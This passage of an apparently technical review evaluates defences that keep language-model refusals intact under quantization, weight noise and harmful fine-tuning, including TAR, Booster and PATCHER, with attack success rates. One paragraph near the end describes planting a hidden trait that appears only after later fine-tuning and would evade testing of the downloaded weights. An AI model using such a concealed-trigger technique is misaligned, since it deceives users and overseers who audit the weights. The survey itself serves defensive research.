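where f is the loss on safe answers. Suppose β is 0.001 and the loss is 0.503 on one side and 0.501 on the other. The fraction is then 0.002/0.002 = 1, so the update moves the weights against v. If the loss had been lower on the first side, it would have moved them along v.

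This estimate, averaged over many random directions, equals the gradient of the noise-averaged loss. Zeroth-order optimization therefore has the same goal as RWP, with β as the noise level. It saves memory because it doesn't need backpropagation, the backward pass through the network that ordinary training uses to calculate gradients. But progress is slow because each pair of losses gives information about only one direction among billions. Liu and colleagues therefore use it only to refine a model after ordinary safety training.

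Their procedure has three stages:

1. Ordinary safety training runs for 100 steps on 800 examples.
2. The researchers disturb one layer at a time, first with noise and then by quantizing it, and add up the resulting increases in loss. They select the layers with the highest totals.
3. Ten zeroth-order steps disturb and update only those layers.

The last stage took 152 seconds, compared with 1,147 for the first, and used about a third as much memory.

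The table separates the effect of refinement from that of the extra safety training. It shows the success rate of attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, measured with the HarmBench classifier. The last column is for a version that skipped the second stage and refined every layer.

| Change to the model | Original | After safety training | After refining selected layers | After refining all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
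| None | 10.7% | 6.7% | 7.0% | 6.7% |
| 4-bit weights | 21.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% | 6.7% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 25.7% | 14.7% | 12.3% | 14.0% |
| Weight noise, σ = 2 | 16.7% | 12.0% | 10.7% | 12.0% |
| Second-strongest activation noise | 25.7% | 21.1% | 19.9% | 19.7% |

Ordinary safety training produced most of the improvement. With 4-bit weights and activations, it lowered the rate by 11 points, and refinement then lowered it by a little over 2 more. In the same test, refinement also improved the results under the other two scoring methods, by 7 points with Llama Guard and 4 with refusal phrases. However, safety training raised the undisturbed model's perplexity from 8.3 to 9.4, while refinement hardly changed it.

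The gain from refinement is small enough that it could be due to chance. The reported rates are multiples of 1/300 or 1/900, which suggests a test of 300 prompts. If so, the fall from 14.7% to 12.3% is a drop from 44 harmful answers to 37, a difference of seven prompts in 300. In Kaya's experiments, even 8-bit quantization changed the verdict on a larger share of prompts than this, without a significant net effect on safety.

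Comparing ways to choose layers also suggests that small differences between models can have large effects. Liu and colleagues repeated the refinement on layers chosen by two pruning rules, SNIP and Wanda. With 4-bit weights and activations, these versions had attack success rates of 16.7% and 19.3%, both worse than with no refinement. They conclude that choosing layers by their sensitivity to disturbance is important. But before quantization, all three versions had the same attack success rate and almost the same perplexity, so the later differences may partly reflect chance differences in rounding errors.

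The method was designed to make models tolerate weight noise, so it is surprising that refining every layer gave no improvement by any of the three scoring methods at σ = 2, the strongest noise in the main results. At σ = 3, reported in the paper's appendix, the HarmBench rate fell only from 11.3% to 11.0%.

Refining selected layers lowered the rate at σ = 2 by the same amount whichever of the three rules was used to choose them, so the cause may be something else these versions had in common. Liu and colleagues list a lower-precision file format only for the runs on selected layers, which could have contributed.

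There is some evidence that the zeroth-order steps themselves help. Liu and colleagues compared 110 steps of ordinary safety training with 100 ordinary steps followed by 10 zeroth-order steps. The version with zeroth-order steps had a lower attack success rate under every disturbance, averaged over the three scoring methods. In Qwen2-7B-Instruct, refining all layers lowered the HarmBench rate from 8.7% to 7.7% with 4-bit weights and from 13.9% to 11.7% under the strongest activation noise, but under weight noise it raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

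Liu and colleagues also prove that a single zeroth-order step reduces the expected robustness gap if the step is small enough. The proof assumes that ordinary training has reached a point where the gradient is exactly zero, which is unlikely after 100 steps. It also doesn't establish how large the reduction will be.

### Disturbing only the weights that matter for safety

Disturbing every weight may be unnecessary if safety depends on only a few. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) apply SAM to a small part of the model in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*. They start from direct preference optimization (DPO), a common training method that makes the better of two answers more likely relative to the worse one.

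To find the relevant weights, they train a probe, a simple classifier that tells safe from unsafe answers using the activations in the model's last layer. The probe gives a direction in activation space. They rank the model's neurons by how closely the vector each one adds to the activations lines up with that direction, and select the top 1%. In their analysis, fewer than 0.5% of the neurons accounted for more than 80% of the rise in loss under a worst-case disturbance.

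Every fifth training step is a SAM step in which the uphill disturbance affects only the selected neurons. The second gradient then updates the whole model. On Llama-3-8B, this raised training time from 46 to 89 minutes.

The attack success rate of Llama-3-8B was 22.9% with DPO and 1.4% with the new method, averaged over two judge models and four sets of harmful requests that differed from the training data. But Dr. DPO, an existing variant designed for unreliable training labels, achieved 2.1% without disturbing the weights.

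A more informative comparison keeps the DPO objective the same and changes only which weights the algorithm disturbs.

| Weights disturbed during training | ASR on new kinds of request, first judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 16.9% |
| Randomly chosen | 28.6% | 16.9% |
| All | 26.8% | 15.1% |
| Selected for safety | 26.3% | 14.1% |

According to the first judge, disturbing only the selected weights lowered the rate by 2.5 points, compared with 2 points for disturbing all the weights. On requests like those in the training data, the first judge rated the selective version slightly worse than plain DPO (27.3% against 26.6%), while the second rated it slightly better. The evidence for selecting weights is therefore weaker than the evidence for using SAM at all.

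It is also unclear what the probe detects. When Yang and colleagues looked up the words closest to its direction, they found mostly obscenities and insults in Llama-3.2-3B and mostly meaningless fragments in Llama-3-8B. The selected neurons may therefore have more to do with offensive language than with refusal.

The training did make the model's loss flatter. The largest curvature was 15.0 with DPO, 9.5 with Dr. DPO and 6.2 with the new method. Yang and colleagues estimate how far the weights can move before the loss crosses a safety threshold τ:

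distance ≈ √(2(τ − L) / λ)

where L is the current loss and λ the largest curvature. If τ − L stays the same, reducing λ from 9.5 to 6.2 lengthens this distance by about 23%. But this is only a prediction. The experiments tested new kinds of request and training data with some labels deliberately reversed. They did not test what happens when someone changes the weights after training.

### Disturbing the activations

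Another approach disturbs the activations instead of the weights. If a layer multiplies its input x by weights W, changing the weights by Δ changes the layer's output by Δx. A model that tolerates disturbed activations should therefore tolerate weight changes that disturb them in a similar way.

In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) call their version Layer-wise Adversarial Patch Training. They collected 4,862 cases from eight models in which noise in one layer turned a safe answer into an unsafe one. They used 60% of the cases for training and kept the rest for testing. For each training case, they added random noise to the layer where the failure had occurred and trained the model to give its original safe answer. The training took only 20 steps.

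Because the training could harm other abilities, they then blended the new weights with the old:

θ = λ · θ(trained) + (1 − λ) · θ(original)

λ was set to the largest value, up to 0.5, that kept accuracy on a common-sense test within 5 points of the original. The table shows how often the three models that already had safety training gave unsafe answers under noise, averaged over the most vulnerable layer and its neighbours.

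| Model | Share of the new weights (λ) | Before | After | School mathematics, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.5 | 57% | 22% | 76%, 75% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.5 | 29% | 9% | 91%, 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.1 | 35% | 28% | 82%, 79% |

The method helped least in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the researchers could keep only a tenth of the weight change without losing too much general ability. On two other sets of harmful requests, Llama's rate of unsafe answers fell only from 45.5% to 44.5% and from 37% to 33%, while the Qwen model's rate fell from 7% to 2% and from 63% to 16%.

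Gu and colleagues compared the trained models only with the originals, not with a model trained on the same safe answers without noise, so the noise may not have caused the improvement. This gap is serious because ordinary safety training produced most of the gains in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. The scoring was also imprecise, since the judge model's labels matched human labels on only 79 of 100 answers.

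Even if the noise did help, it may not prepare a model for fine-tuning. Random noise disturbs the activations differently each time, whereas a fixed weight change affects similar prompts in similar ways. Fine-tuning could shift the activations for every harmful prompt towards compliance, and the model would not have been trained against such a consistent shift.

### Why tolerance of noise may not protect against fine-tuning

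The same problem arises for methods that add random noise to the weights, and a simple example shows how large it can be. Imagine a model with 1,000 independent directions in weight space. The loss has a curvature of 0.01 in 999 of them and 100 in the last one, so the trace is 999 × 0.01 + 100, or about 110. Random noise with σ = 0.05 raises the loss on average by

½ × 0.05² × 110 ≈ 0.14

The noise has a typical length of 0.05 × √1,000, or about 1.58. A step of the same length straight along the sharp direction raises the loss by

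½ × 100 × 1.58² ≈ 125

which is about 900 times as much. In a real model, the quadratic formula would stop being accurate long before this point, but the direction of a change can clearly matter far more than its size. Even a step a tenth as long would raise the loss by 1.25, nine times the average effect of the noise.

Random noise does little damage because only about a thousandth of its squared length lies along the sharp direction. RWP would still tend to flatten that direction, which contributes 100 of the 110 units of trace. But language models have billions of weights. With even a million flat directions instead of 999, the flat directions' combined trace would be 10,000. Removing the sharp direction completely would then reduce the average effect of noise by only 1%, so RWP would do little to flatten it.

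Chen and colleagues found a similar contrast in real models. In Qwen2.5-7B, they estimated with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave refusal unchanged at a noise level of 0.01. But a short move in the worst direction they found destroyed all the abilities they measured.

They then looked at the directions in which fine-tuning moves the weights. After further training on data similar to the original data, the direction was about as harmless as a random one. After training on a public instruction dataset, the safe region was narrower. After training on harmful data, safety collapsed a short distance along the direction, while mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up about as well as in random directions.

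SAM should do better than RWP here, because it perturbs the weights mainly along sharp directions. If the weights in the example are 0.01 away from the minimum in every direction, the gradient is 0.0001 in each flat direction and 1 in the sharp one. SAM's uphill step therefore goes almost entirely along the sharp direction.

The best evidence that this works comes from unlearning. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, wanted to stop a model from recovering removed knowledge when someone trains it further. They minimize

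max F(θ + δ) + λ · R(θ), over all δ of length at most ρ

where F is low when the model has forgotten the unwanted material, R is low when it has kept its other abilities, and λ sets the balance between them. SAM disturbs the weights only in the first term. If an attacker simply reverses the forgetting objective, the first step of the attack goes in exactly the direction that SAM disturbs.

Fan and colleagues report that SAM consistently made relearning harder on two standard benchmarks, one on hazardous knowledge and one on copyrighted text. Other ways of smoothing the loss also helped, so some protection is possible without searching for the worst direction. The result may not apply to refusal training, because unlearning removes knowledge, while refusal training leaves it in place and changes how the model responds. SAM also accounts for only one step, whereas an attacker can take many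 and change direction along the way. Developers can prepare a model for this by simulating multi-step attacks during training.

Chen and colleagues are more optimistic about training with random noise. They prove that a larger basin around the weights limits the damage from any fine-tuning, including harmful fine-tuning. But the proof is for a specially constructed smoothed model, so its guarantee does not directly cover an ordinary model with one fixed set of weights. They also report that training for tolerance of random noise reduced catastrophic forgetting during later fine-tuning. This suggests that such training could help with benign fine-tuning, at least when the new data resemble the old.

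### Which weight changes these methods help with

The evidence is strongest for random noise in image classifiers, where RWP produced large gains with a known drawback. It is much weaker for language models. Zeroth-order refinement gave small and uneven improvements under quantization and activation noise, and its benefit under weight noise is doubtful. Training against disturbed activations reduced failures under the same kind of disturbance, but the experiment did not control for the effect of ordinary safety training. Selective geometry control improved refusal of unfamiliar requests, but unfamiliar requests do not involve a change to the weights.

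None of these experiments tested pruning or whether refusals last longer under harmful fine-tuning. The closest evidence is SAM's success against relearning. A developer who mainly expects users to quantize a model should first try more ordinary safety training, which gave the largest gain in the one study that measured both it and refinement. The developer should then check whether refinement adds anything in the exact format users will run.

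## Training against simulated fine-tuning

Random noise and single uphill steps are crude imitations of fine-tuning, which moves the weights a long way in directions that depend on its data. Before release, a developer can instead simulate the fine-tuning itself by training a copy of the model on harmful data, measuring how the copy behaves, and adjusting the original so that the next copy behaves better. Peter Henderson and colleagues proposed this kind of training in 2023 for an older and smaller type of language model. Later researchers have mostly tried to make it practical for large models.

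### The two-level problem

The training has an inner and an outer loop. The inner loop plays the attacker, starting from the model's weights θ and taking T ordinary training steps on harmful data:

z₀ = θ, and then zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − η · ∇L₋(zₜ)

Here L₋ is the loss on harmful answers, ∇L₋ is its gradient, and η is the learning rate. The outer loop adjusts the starting weights θ to minimise L₊(z_T), where L₊ is the loss on safe answers and z_T are the weights at the end of the attack.

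To improve θ, the outer loop needs to know how a small change in the starting weights would affect the loss after the attack. The chain rule gives the exact answer:

(I − ηH₀)(I − ηH₁) … (I − ηH_{T−1}) · ∇L₊(z_T)

Hₜ is the Hessian of the harmful loss at step t, and I is the identity matrix. Each step adds a bracket because changing the weights also changes the gradient that the attacker follows next.

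For a model with a billion weights, each Hessian has a billion billion entries. A program can multiply by a Hessian without writing it out, but it must still record every step of the attack and work backwards through them all. Each update to θ also makes the simulated attack slightly out of date, so the program must simulate a new attack for the next update.

Most methods therefore leave out the bracketed terms. They calculate the gradient at the attacked weights, ∇L₊(z_T), and apply it directly to the starting weights. This is called a first-order approximation.

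For example, if a model has a single weight w and the harmful loss is ½(w − 1)², the attacker pulls w towards 1. With η = 0.1, each step moves w a tenth of the remaining distance. If the developer changes the starting weight, only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of that change is left after ten steps. The approximation ignores this shrinkage and treats the whole change as remaining, so its gradient has the right direction but is almost three times as large as it should be.

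After 50 steps only 0.5% of the move is left, so in this example no starting point can withstand a long attack. Real models have more complicated losses with many valleys. The starting point may affect which valley the attacker reaches, and every defence of this kind depends on that effect.

### Earlier methods and their assumptions

In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) imitated the effect of fine-tuning on a model's activations without simulating the fine-tuning itself. They had noticed that fine-tuning data with more harmful examples caused a larger shift in the model's activations on prompts from its safety training. Their method finds the shift in activations, up to a fixed total size, that most increases the loss on safe answers. It then trains the model to give those answers despite the shift, much as sharpness-aware minimization does for shifts in the weights. They report up to 9.8%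 fewer harmful answers after later fine-tuning. The method assumes that this fine-tuning will shift the activations only by a limited amount. It was designed for a paid service in which the provider runs the fine-tuning and a customer slips harmful examples into the data.

Vaccine trains the model only on safe answers. Representation noising (RepNoise), which Domenic Rosati and colleagues introduced in 2024, also uses harmful ones. It trains the model until its activations on harmful questions and answers resemble random noise, in the hope that they will contain nothing an attacker can use. This assumes that an attacker has to work with the representations present at release, but Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Booster* that harmful fine-tuning can still reshape them under some conditions.

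Booster simulates a single step of the attack. It minimizes

f(θ) + λ · [h(θ) − h(θ − s · g/‖g‖)]

where f is the loss on safe answers, h is the loss on harmful answers, g is the gradient of h, s is the length of the simulated step, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The square bracket measures how much the step helps the attacker. If it lowers the harmful loss from 2.0 to 1.6, the penalty is 0.4λ. If it lowers the loss only to 1.9, the penalty is 0.1λ. Training therefore favours weights from which harmful fine-tuning starts slowly.

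The exact gradient of this penalty contains a Hessian, because changing θ also changes the direction of the simulated step. Huang and colleagues ignore that effect and use

∇f(θ) + λ · [∇h(θ) − ∇h(θ′)]

where θ′ is the point after the step. Each update then needs three ordinary gradients. Booster assumes that an attack with a slow first step will stay slow, and that the attacker's data will resemble the provider's harmful examples. In the Booster experiments, both sets of harmful data came from the same distribution.

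*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduces Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a method designed for models that anyone can download and retrain. TAR simulates 64 steps of fine-tuning for each update to the starting weights. To get more out of each simulation, it also measures the loss at points along the way, such as every fourth step. In the version for refusals, the outer loop trains the model to prefer a refusal to a harmful answer at all of these points. A second loss term keeps the activations on ordinary text close to their original values. Even with the first-order approximation, 100 updates to the starting weights required 6,400 simulated steps.

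The choice of outer loss mattered a great deal. In a version meant to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, Tamirisa and colleagues first tried to maximise the attacker's loss. After this training, the loss rose sharply in the first few simulated steps but was low again in the later ones. They got better results by training the model to keep its probability spread evenly over the possible next tokens, which eventually held back the simulated attacker at every step.

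TAR was much better at suppressing hazardous knowledge than at preserving refusals. After a range of attacks, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 35% of questions on hazardous biology correctly with TAR and 71% without it. Guessing would give 25%. In the refusal experiment, the average attack success rate after harmful fine-tuning was 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% without it, and TAR lowered the model's score for conversation quality from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. TAR assumes that the attacks sampled in training represent later ones, and that an attacker will use far less computation than pretraining took.

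*AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, 2025) replaced the simulated fine-tuning with a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs weights for another network. The hypernetwork takes the model's activations on a harmful prompt as input and directly produces the result of an attack. Its output is a low-rank patch, a change to a weight matrix made by multiplying two thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a rank-16 patch needs about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

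Training alternates between the two networks. First the hypernetwork learns to produce patches that make the model prefer harmful answers. Then the model learns to prefer safe answers with the patch in place, and is separately trained on ordinary tasks without it. Producing a patch is much faster than fine-tuning, and the gradient can be computed through the hypernetwork without dropping any terms.

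Sanyal and colleagues tested ten models with 0.6 to 27 billion weights. After fine-tuning on partly harmful data, the share of unsafe answers averaged 39% with ordinary safety training, 10% with Booster and 7% with AntiDote. But AntiDote is exact only for the attacker it simulates. It relies on real fine-tuning changing the model in ways that resemble the hypernetwork's patches.

### How PATCHER works

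Low-rank changes are common because they need little computation, but anyone who downloads a model can also retrain all its weights. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (June 2026), by a team mostly at Tsinghua University, presents PATCHER, a defence against such retraining. PATCHER simulates hundreds of steps of full fine-tuning and reuses each simulation many times to save computation.

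Training consists of 15 rounds with two stages each:

1. **Attack.** The algorithm copies the current weights θ and fine-tunes the copy on harmful examples for 300 steps. It records the displacement δ, which is the weights of the attacked copy minus θ.
2. **Defence.** The algorithm goes back to θ and trains for 1,000 steps on harmful requests paired with safe answers. It keeps δ fixed and minimizes α · L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L(θ).

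L is the loss on the safe answers. The first term trains the model to answer safely after the displacement, and the second trains it to answer safely without it. The main experiments used α = 0.5, which weights the two terms equally. A larger α made the model more resistant, but α = 1, which removes the second term, sometimes left it incoherent.

Because δ is fixed, the gradient of the first term is the ordinary gradient at θ + δ, and computing it requires no Hessians. The loss has the same form as in training with random weight noise, except that δ comes from an actual run of harmful training.

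Because PATCHER reuses δ, its 15 rounds needed only 4,500 attack steps for 15,000 defence steps. Running a new 300-step attack for every defence step would have taken 4.5 million attack steps. PATCHER still took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training and used 26% more memory. Running the two stages in parallel on separate GPUs, with slightly outdated attacks, reduced the time to 1.55 times that of ordinary training and gave similar results in most tests.

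### The two propositions

PATCHER's gradient is an approximation because it drops the Hessians, may simulate too short an attack, and uses an old δ. The Tsinghua team prove two propositions about the resulting error, which they measure as the difference between PATCHER's gradient and the exact one, relative to the size of the exact one.

The first proposition concerns an attack that runs for longer than the simulation. If the simulation has T_train steps and the real attack T_test, the relative error is at most about

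η · [M₋ · T_test + M₊ · G · (T_test − T_train)]

M₋ and M₊ are upper limits on the curvature of the harmful and safe losses. G is an upper limit on the size of the harmful gradient compared with the safe one along the last part of the attack. The second term shrinks as the simulated attack approaches the length of the real one, which is the argument for simulating many steps. The first term comes from dropping the Hessians. It grows with the length of the real attack, and simulating more steps doesn't remove it.

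The second proposition shows that, if the two attacks have the same length T, reusing the same δ for k defence steps adds at most about η² · M₋ · M₊ · T · k to the error. With a small learning rate, η² is tiny, so the team concludes that moderate reuse does little harm.

But k can be large. The error from the missing Hessians is about η · M₋ · T, and reuse adds an error about η · M₊ · k times as large. With the learning rate of 0.00001 and the 1,000 defence steps in the main experiments, this factor is M₊/100, so reuse is a minor problem only if M₊, the curvature of the safe loss, is well below 100.

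The experiments show a limit of this kind. The attack success rate on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, rose from 8.8% with 200 defence steps per displacement to 11.0% with 500 and 18.2% with 1,000.

Both propositions assume that the attacker uses plain gradient descent with the same data and small learning rate as the simulation, and that the attack stays in a region where the limits on curvature hold. The experiments instead used AdamW, a training algorithm that rescales the step for each weight. Even when the assumptions hold, the propositions describe only the accuracy of the gradient. They don't guarantee that training will find weights that stay safe, and they set no limit on the attack success rate.

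### PATCHER's results

For the main experiment, the team trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a pretrained model with 1.5 billion weights, to follow everyday instructions. They then applied one of five kinds of safety training and fine-tuned the model on a mix of harmful examples and data from an ordinary task. The table shows the attack success rate on AdvBench after fine-tuning, averaged over five runs, for each of three sources of harmful examples. The simulated attacks in PATCHER's training used different examples from the first source.

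| Safety training | First source | Second source | Third source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.0% | 70.4% | 76.1% |
| Vaccine | 72.6% | 78.5% | 84.5% |
| Booster | 57.4% | 68.2% | 77.7% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 92.1% | 97.0% |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 37.1% | 71.4% |

PATCHER's advantage over ordinary safety training was 38 percentage points for the first source, 33 for the second and 5 for the third. The 5-point difference is smaller than the standard deviation between runs of ordinary training, which was 6 points. PATCHER had a larger advantage for the third source on two other collections of harmful requests, scoring 57.3% on HEx-PHI and 15.7% on BeaverTails, compared with 71.1% and 25.2% for ordinary training (lower is better).

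TAR's poor results are weak evidence against its mechanism. To keep the training budgets comparable, the team gave TAR only 250 updates to the starting weights, whereas ordinary safety training had 15,000. Booster also did far worse here than in the AntiDote experiments, where it removed about three quarters of the unsafe answers. A defence's ranking therefore depends heavily on who tests it and how.

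PATCHER also helped in larger models, although many attacks still succeeded. After fine-tuning on the first source, the rate on AdvBench was 33.1% for Qwen3-4B, compared with 56.2% for ordinary safety training. For Llama-3-8B it was 56.4%, compared with 90.7%. The version of TAR released by its designers reached 80.8% on the same model.

The size of PATCHER's advantage also depends on the judge. One judge model, Qwen3-Max, scored each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. After fine-tuning on the first source, an average of 51% of answers across the three collections of requests were harmful with ordinary safety training, compared with 21% with PATCHER. PATCHER's rate was also lower with four other judge models, but by only 3 to 6 points. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, the rates were 21.6% for ordinary safety training and 16.9% for PATCHER, and PATCHER's rate had a standard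 deviation of 4.7 points between runs.

A comparison with human labels gives some reason to trust Qwen3-Max as a judge. A student labelled 650 answers by hand and marked 137 as harmful. Qwen3-Max marked 139, including 108 of the student's 137. But this check doesn't show whether Qwen3-Max makes the same kinds of mistake on PATCHER's answers as on the other models' answers. PATCHER probably makes refusals more durable under the attack it trained against, though by an uncertain amount.

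### General durability or resistance to the simulated attack

A model trained against simulated fine-tuning may be less sensitive to harmful fine-tuning in general, or only to the changes it encountered in training. The digital organisms that evolved robustness faced random mutations throughout their genomes. Simulated fine-tuning changes a model's weights in a much narrower set of directions, so there is less reason to expect it to produce general robustness.

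These defences still generalize to some attacks they were not trained against. TAR's protection of biology knowledge held up consistently against attacks nearly eight times as long as the simulated ones, and longer simulations made it last longer. PATCHER gave little protection with 50 simulated steps and much more with 300, after which the gains levelled off. Each round of PATCHER's training simulated a new attack by fine-tuning on randomly chosen harmful examples. The loss on safe answers rose more slowly during these attacks in later rounds, so the defence had carried over from earlier weight changes to new ones.

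PATCHER also helped against jailbreak prompts, which don't change the weights. Compared with ordinary safety training, it lowered the success rates of three types of jailbreak from 54% to 15%, from 12% to 2% and from 96% to 54%. Gaining resistance to both weight changes and jailbreak prompts resembles genetic and environmental canalization arising together in biology.

The protection carries over less well to attacks of a different kind. Tamirisa and colleagues added to TAR's training one type of attack that had broken earlier versions. This lowered the model's accuracy on the biology questions after such attacks from 58.7% to 29.7%. Averaged over all 26 attacks in the test, accuracy fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. Two of the 26 were of the added type, so accuracy after the other 24 must have fallen by about 8 points on average, compared with 29 for the added type.

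TAR's protection can depend on the order of the attacker's training data. Because of a bug in a software library, the first tests of TAR used only orders that had occurred in TAR's training. After Tamirisa and colleagues fixed the bug, the protection still held against attacks up to about eight times as long as those simulated in training, but against longer attacks it varied with the order of the data.

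The Tsinghua team likewise looked for attacks that could defeat PATCHER. Changing common training settings raised the average success rate of attacks on PATCHER to as much as 64%, compared with 80% for ordinary safety training under the same settings. In four tests with different training objectives, PATCHER did better than ordinary safety training in two and worse in two. It lost much of its advantage against the low-rank attacks that were strong enough to break ordinary safety training, reducing their success rate by only 6 to 11 points. The team suggests simulating a wider variety of attacks.

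Attackers can also train for longer. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, examined 15 defences and argued that each protects a model only against a limited attack, such as a small disturbance or a short simulated attack. They tested six of these, including Vaccine and Booster, on four models with 7 to 8 billion weights by continuing the same harmful fine-tuning and checking the models along the way.

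In all 72 runs, the defended model was more harmful at the end than at release. The average increase was 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the smallest was 0.022. In the most intensive attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, all six defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one scored 0.528. As in the single-weight example, a long enough attack had erased nearly all the effect of the starting point.

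One defence did hold on one model, Zephyr-7B. The model's harmfulness never rose above 0.069, but the defence had reduced its general ability at release from 0.664 to 0.425. Zloczower and colleagues did not test TAR, RepNoise, AntiDote or PATCHER. In tests by PATCHER's own team, PATCHER kept its lead when the attack ran longer on a fixed set of examples, but the lead shrank when the attack used more examples.

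### Training beneath a frozen adapter

A small proof-of-concept experiment used a similar idea to limit emergent misalignment, the spread of narrow bad behaviour to a model's general character.

The experimenter trained an adapter, a small set of add-on weights, to make Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct give bad medical advice. The experimenter then froze the adapter and trained the model's own weights to match the unmodified model's answers to prompts unrelated to medicine. Training alternated between batches with the adapter attached and batches without it. The experimenter repeated this for five rounds, each with a new adapter.

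The attached adapter is a displacement δ in PATCHER's terms, and alternating between training with and without it gives the displaced and undisplaced weights equal importance. Both methods train the model at a point in weight space that later training might reach. PATCHER trains it to answer harmful requests safely there, while this experiment trains it to behave normally on everything outside the harmful topic.

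The table shows how often the model misbehaved when given new harmful fine-tuning before and after the five rounds. Only the medical data had been used in the training.

| New fine-tuning data | Misbehaviour in general | Misbehaviour on the topic itself |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 26% → 11% | 56% → 46% |
| Bad financial advice | 51% → 26% | 90% → 92% |
| Bad sports advice | 22% → 9% | 90% → 91% |

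General misbehaviour fell by about half or more for all three topics, including the two not used in training, so the displaced training had taught the model something that carried over to different weight changes. This is closer to buffering than the results on refusals were, because fine-tuning still taught the model the narrow behaviour, but that behaviour spread less. Confirming that the displaced training caused the improvement would require a control model given the same amount of extra training with no adapter attached, since more practice at normal behaviour might have helped by itself.

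The same technique can plant a behaviour that stays hidden until someone fine-tunes the model. In another part of the experiment, the model learned to express a love of owls whenever an adapter for bad financial advice was attached, and to behave normally otherwise. It named the owl as its favourite animal 92% of the time after new fine-tuning on bad financial advice, and 64% and 74% of the time after fine-tuning on the other two kinds of bad advice. A supplier could hide a more dangerous trait this way, and a customer who tested only the downloaded weights would not find it.

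## Teaching aligned behaviour earlier in training

The defences described so far mostly start from a model that has finished pretraining, but developers can also teach the behaviour they want during pretraining. Safety training normally comes last, so it may adjust parts of the network that many other tasks also use. Later training on those tasks would then disturb the aligned behaviour. A model trained on the behaviour during pretraining might instead develop parts dedicated to it, which later training would mostly leave unchanged.

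If training resembles an organism's development, teaching aligned behaviour early would make it stable before later training could push the model towards other behaviour. Elasticity, if it is real, would then help preserve the aligned behaviour.

### Early exposure and later forgetting

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*. They pretrained a model on general web text, post-trained it on a smaller specialised dataset, and then fine-tuned it on other data, as a downstream user might. They also mixed a share λ of the specialised dataset into pretraining, varying it from none to one complete pass. They measured the loss on specialised text right after post-training (the immediate loss) and again after fine-tuning (the retained loss).

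The models first learned from texts about music or from FLAN, a collection of instructions with answers, and were then trained on chemistry, music or instructions. None of these tasks was about safety. Most models had 135 million weights and were pretrained on about 10 billion tokens. A few had 1 billion weights and were pretrained on 20 billion tokens.

In the most controlled comparison, small models were post-trained on music until their loss on unseen music text stopped improving, and then trained on chemistry. The immediate loss, measured before the chemistry training, was almost the same for every level of early exposure (λ), but models with more early exposure had lower retained loss afterwards. This held for music datasets of 30, 150 and 300 million tokens. A developer who tested the models only before release would therefore have missed the benefit of early exposure.

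Early exposure also gave these models extra training on music, which could explain the result. Feng and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison in which every model trained on each music text exactly once. With 300 million tokens and λ = 0.25, for example, a model trained on 75 million during pretraining and 225 million during post-training. A larger λ now made the immediate loss worse, because less music remained for post-training. It still improved the retained loss, so timing matters even when the amount of data is fixed.

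Feng and colleagues conclude that the best split lies between the two extremes. But they also report that retention improved consistently as λ rose, so a middle value seems best only if the goal is good performance both before and after fine-tuning.

Gentler fine-tuning causes less forgetting but teaches the model less. The researchers therefore tried many training settings and compared the best retention at each level of performance on the new task. Early exposure improved this trade-off in all four combinations of tasks in models with 135 million weights. At 1 billion weights, it helped when the specialised data were about music but not when they were FLAN instructions. It also helped with Tulu 3, a modern post-training mixture that includes some safety examples. That test is the closest to alignment, but the researchers measured loss on the whole mixture, not whether refusals survived.

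Results from a larger public model, OLMo-2-7B, give indirect support. After fine-tuning on chemistry, the model forgot post-training examples about a quarter as much if they were already familiar to the pretrained model, even when it had predicted familiar and unfamiliar examples equally well after post-training. This is only a correlation, because familiar examples may differ in other ways.

### How separate storage could protect a skill

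Feng and colleagues explain their results with a two-layer linear network, which multiplies its input by one matrix of weights and then by another. Under their assumptions, the network splits into independent features, each with a strength ab, where a comes from one layer and b from the other. This is the earlier toy model with weights y and z, repeated many times. Apart from a constant factor, the loss on one feature is

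½v(ab − t)²

where t is the strength that the current task requires and v measures how much the task's inputs vary along that feature. Gradient descent changes a in proportion to v(ab − t)b, and b in proportion to v(ab − t)a.

If a task never uses a feature, v is zero and training does not change the feature. If a and b are both zero, both changes are also zero, so a feature that is missing when post-training starts stays missing.

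Some features have the same required strength in every task. *Inconsistent* features occur in every task, but with different required strengths. *Specialised* features occur only in the post-training data. A network of this kind learns the strongest features first, and pretraining ends before it has learned them all. Without early exposure, it never learns the specialised features. If a share α of the pretraining data comes from the specialised dataset, a specialised feature with required strength β has an effective strength of αβ. With β = 20, a share of 5% gives an effective strength of 1, so a little exposure can be enough for the network to learn a strong feature.

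Suppose the best strength for an inconsistent feature is 1 in pretraining, 3 in post-training and 1 again in later fine-tuning. A model without early exposure learns the post-training task by raising the strength to 3. Fine-tuning then lowers it back to 1, which adds (3 − 1)² = 4 to the squared error on the post-training task. A model with early exposure stores the skill in specialised features that fine-tuning doesn't change, so its error on that task doesn't increase.

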